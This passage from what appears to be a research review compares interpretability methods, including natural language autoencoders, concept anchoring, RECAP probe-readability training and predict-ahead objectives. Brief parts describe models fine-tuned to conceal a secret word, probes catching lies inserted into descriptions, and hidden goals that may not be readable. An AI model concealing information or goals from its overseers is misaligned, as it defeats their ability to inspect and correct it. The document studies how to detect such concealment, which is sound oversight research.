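In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed individual claims in descriptions one at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. For a published autoencoder for Qwen, it got worse for only about 2% of specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses claims that do matter. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it, which suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on the description's general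 topic.

The general topic of a description can be enough to expose a secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The researchers subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's and had an autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. They are useful leads for further tests, even if their details are unreliable.

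### Shaping hidden states without a bottleneck

Some methods change training to make hidden states easier to read but leave every path to the output open. Concept anchoring, for example, gives selected concepts a fixed place in the hidden states. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* tested it on a tiny network that compresses a colour into four numbers and rebuilds it. Training pulled red towards a chosen point, pulled vivid colours towards a plane, kept all colours at a similar distance from the centre and pushed different colours apart. The "red" label was noisy, and even pure red received it only half the time.

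Vivid colours formed a colour wheel with red in the intended place. The post takes this as a sign that one anchored concept can organise the rest, but the plane and the forces pushing colours apart could produce a wheel without the anchor. The anchor then fixes the wheel's rotation but not which side of red the greens appear on, because a mirror image would satisfy the same losses equally well. The method's practical value depends on whether removing red at the chosen point leaves other colours intact, a test the post defers to later work.

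Dingeto's own method, RECAP, trains a model so that probes can read selected content. During training, small linear predictors try to read the content from a hidden state, and the model's loss becomes

L = L_LM + w L_read

L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss, L_read is the predictors' error, and w is the weight on L_read. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, Dingeto chose 64 words whose presence should be readable. New probes, trained separately from the predictors, detected the words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary model. The language-modelling loss rose by about 0.01 nats, too little to distinguish from no change. With 512 words and a larger w, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

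This content also gives people something to check descriptions against. Dingeto edited descriptions to contain lies while keeping their reconstruction scores high. A probe on the RECAP model still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. But the extra loss only requires the information to be present. The model could store it in a part of the hidden state that later layers ignore, so finding the information still doesn't show that the model uses it.

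Predict-ahead objectives train a model to predict its own later hidden states, or several future tokens, as well as the next token, and need no concept labels in training. In a small experiment, transformers moved around a grid and received only the pattern of nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to track their position. A linear probe read the exact position about 71% of the time after ordinary training and about 95% of the time after predict-ahead training. A nonlinear probe did not close the gap, so the ordinary model held less information about its position. The gap widened in models four times as large.

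All the predict-ahead objectives in the grid experiment worked about equally well, so the benefit seems to come from predicting further ahead rather than from any particular method. Position is useful for predicting what comes next, but there is no similar reason for a hidden goal to be easy to read, and the experiment didn't test for hidden goals.

### Direct comparisons

Researchers have rarely compared built-in and post-hoc methods on the same task, and Shani notes that the field has no shared benchmark for doing so. In one of the few direct comparisons, Hewitt and colleagues tested both on gender bias and found that editing the Backpack model's sense vectors worked far better than editing an ordinary transformer. But the edit to the transformer changed only the job title's starting vector, and editing later hidden states might have worked better.

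Tamkin and colleagues' codes also identified the states of a simple machine more precisely than the best single neurons in an ordinary network did. Single neurons are a weak baseline, because a method applied after training can combine many of them.

A fairer test would be to train two models on the same data with the same compute, one with a concept layer and one without. Researchers could use the concept layer's labels to train probes on the ordinary model, so that both approaches had the same vocabulary. They could then try to change the same concepts in both models, and compare how often they succeeded and what else changed. Steerling-8B would be a good candidate, because its residual term restores the hidden state exactly. An ordinary model's last hidden state can also be written as a sum of probe directions and a remainder, so an exact breakdown of the logits would not by itself show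 that the built-in design is better. The comparison should also include a behaviour that depends on something missing from the concept list, such as the dates in the decimal errors.
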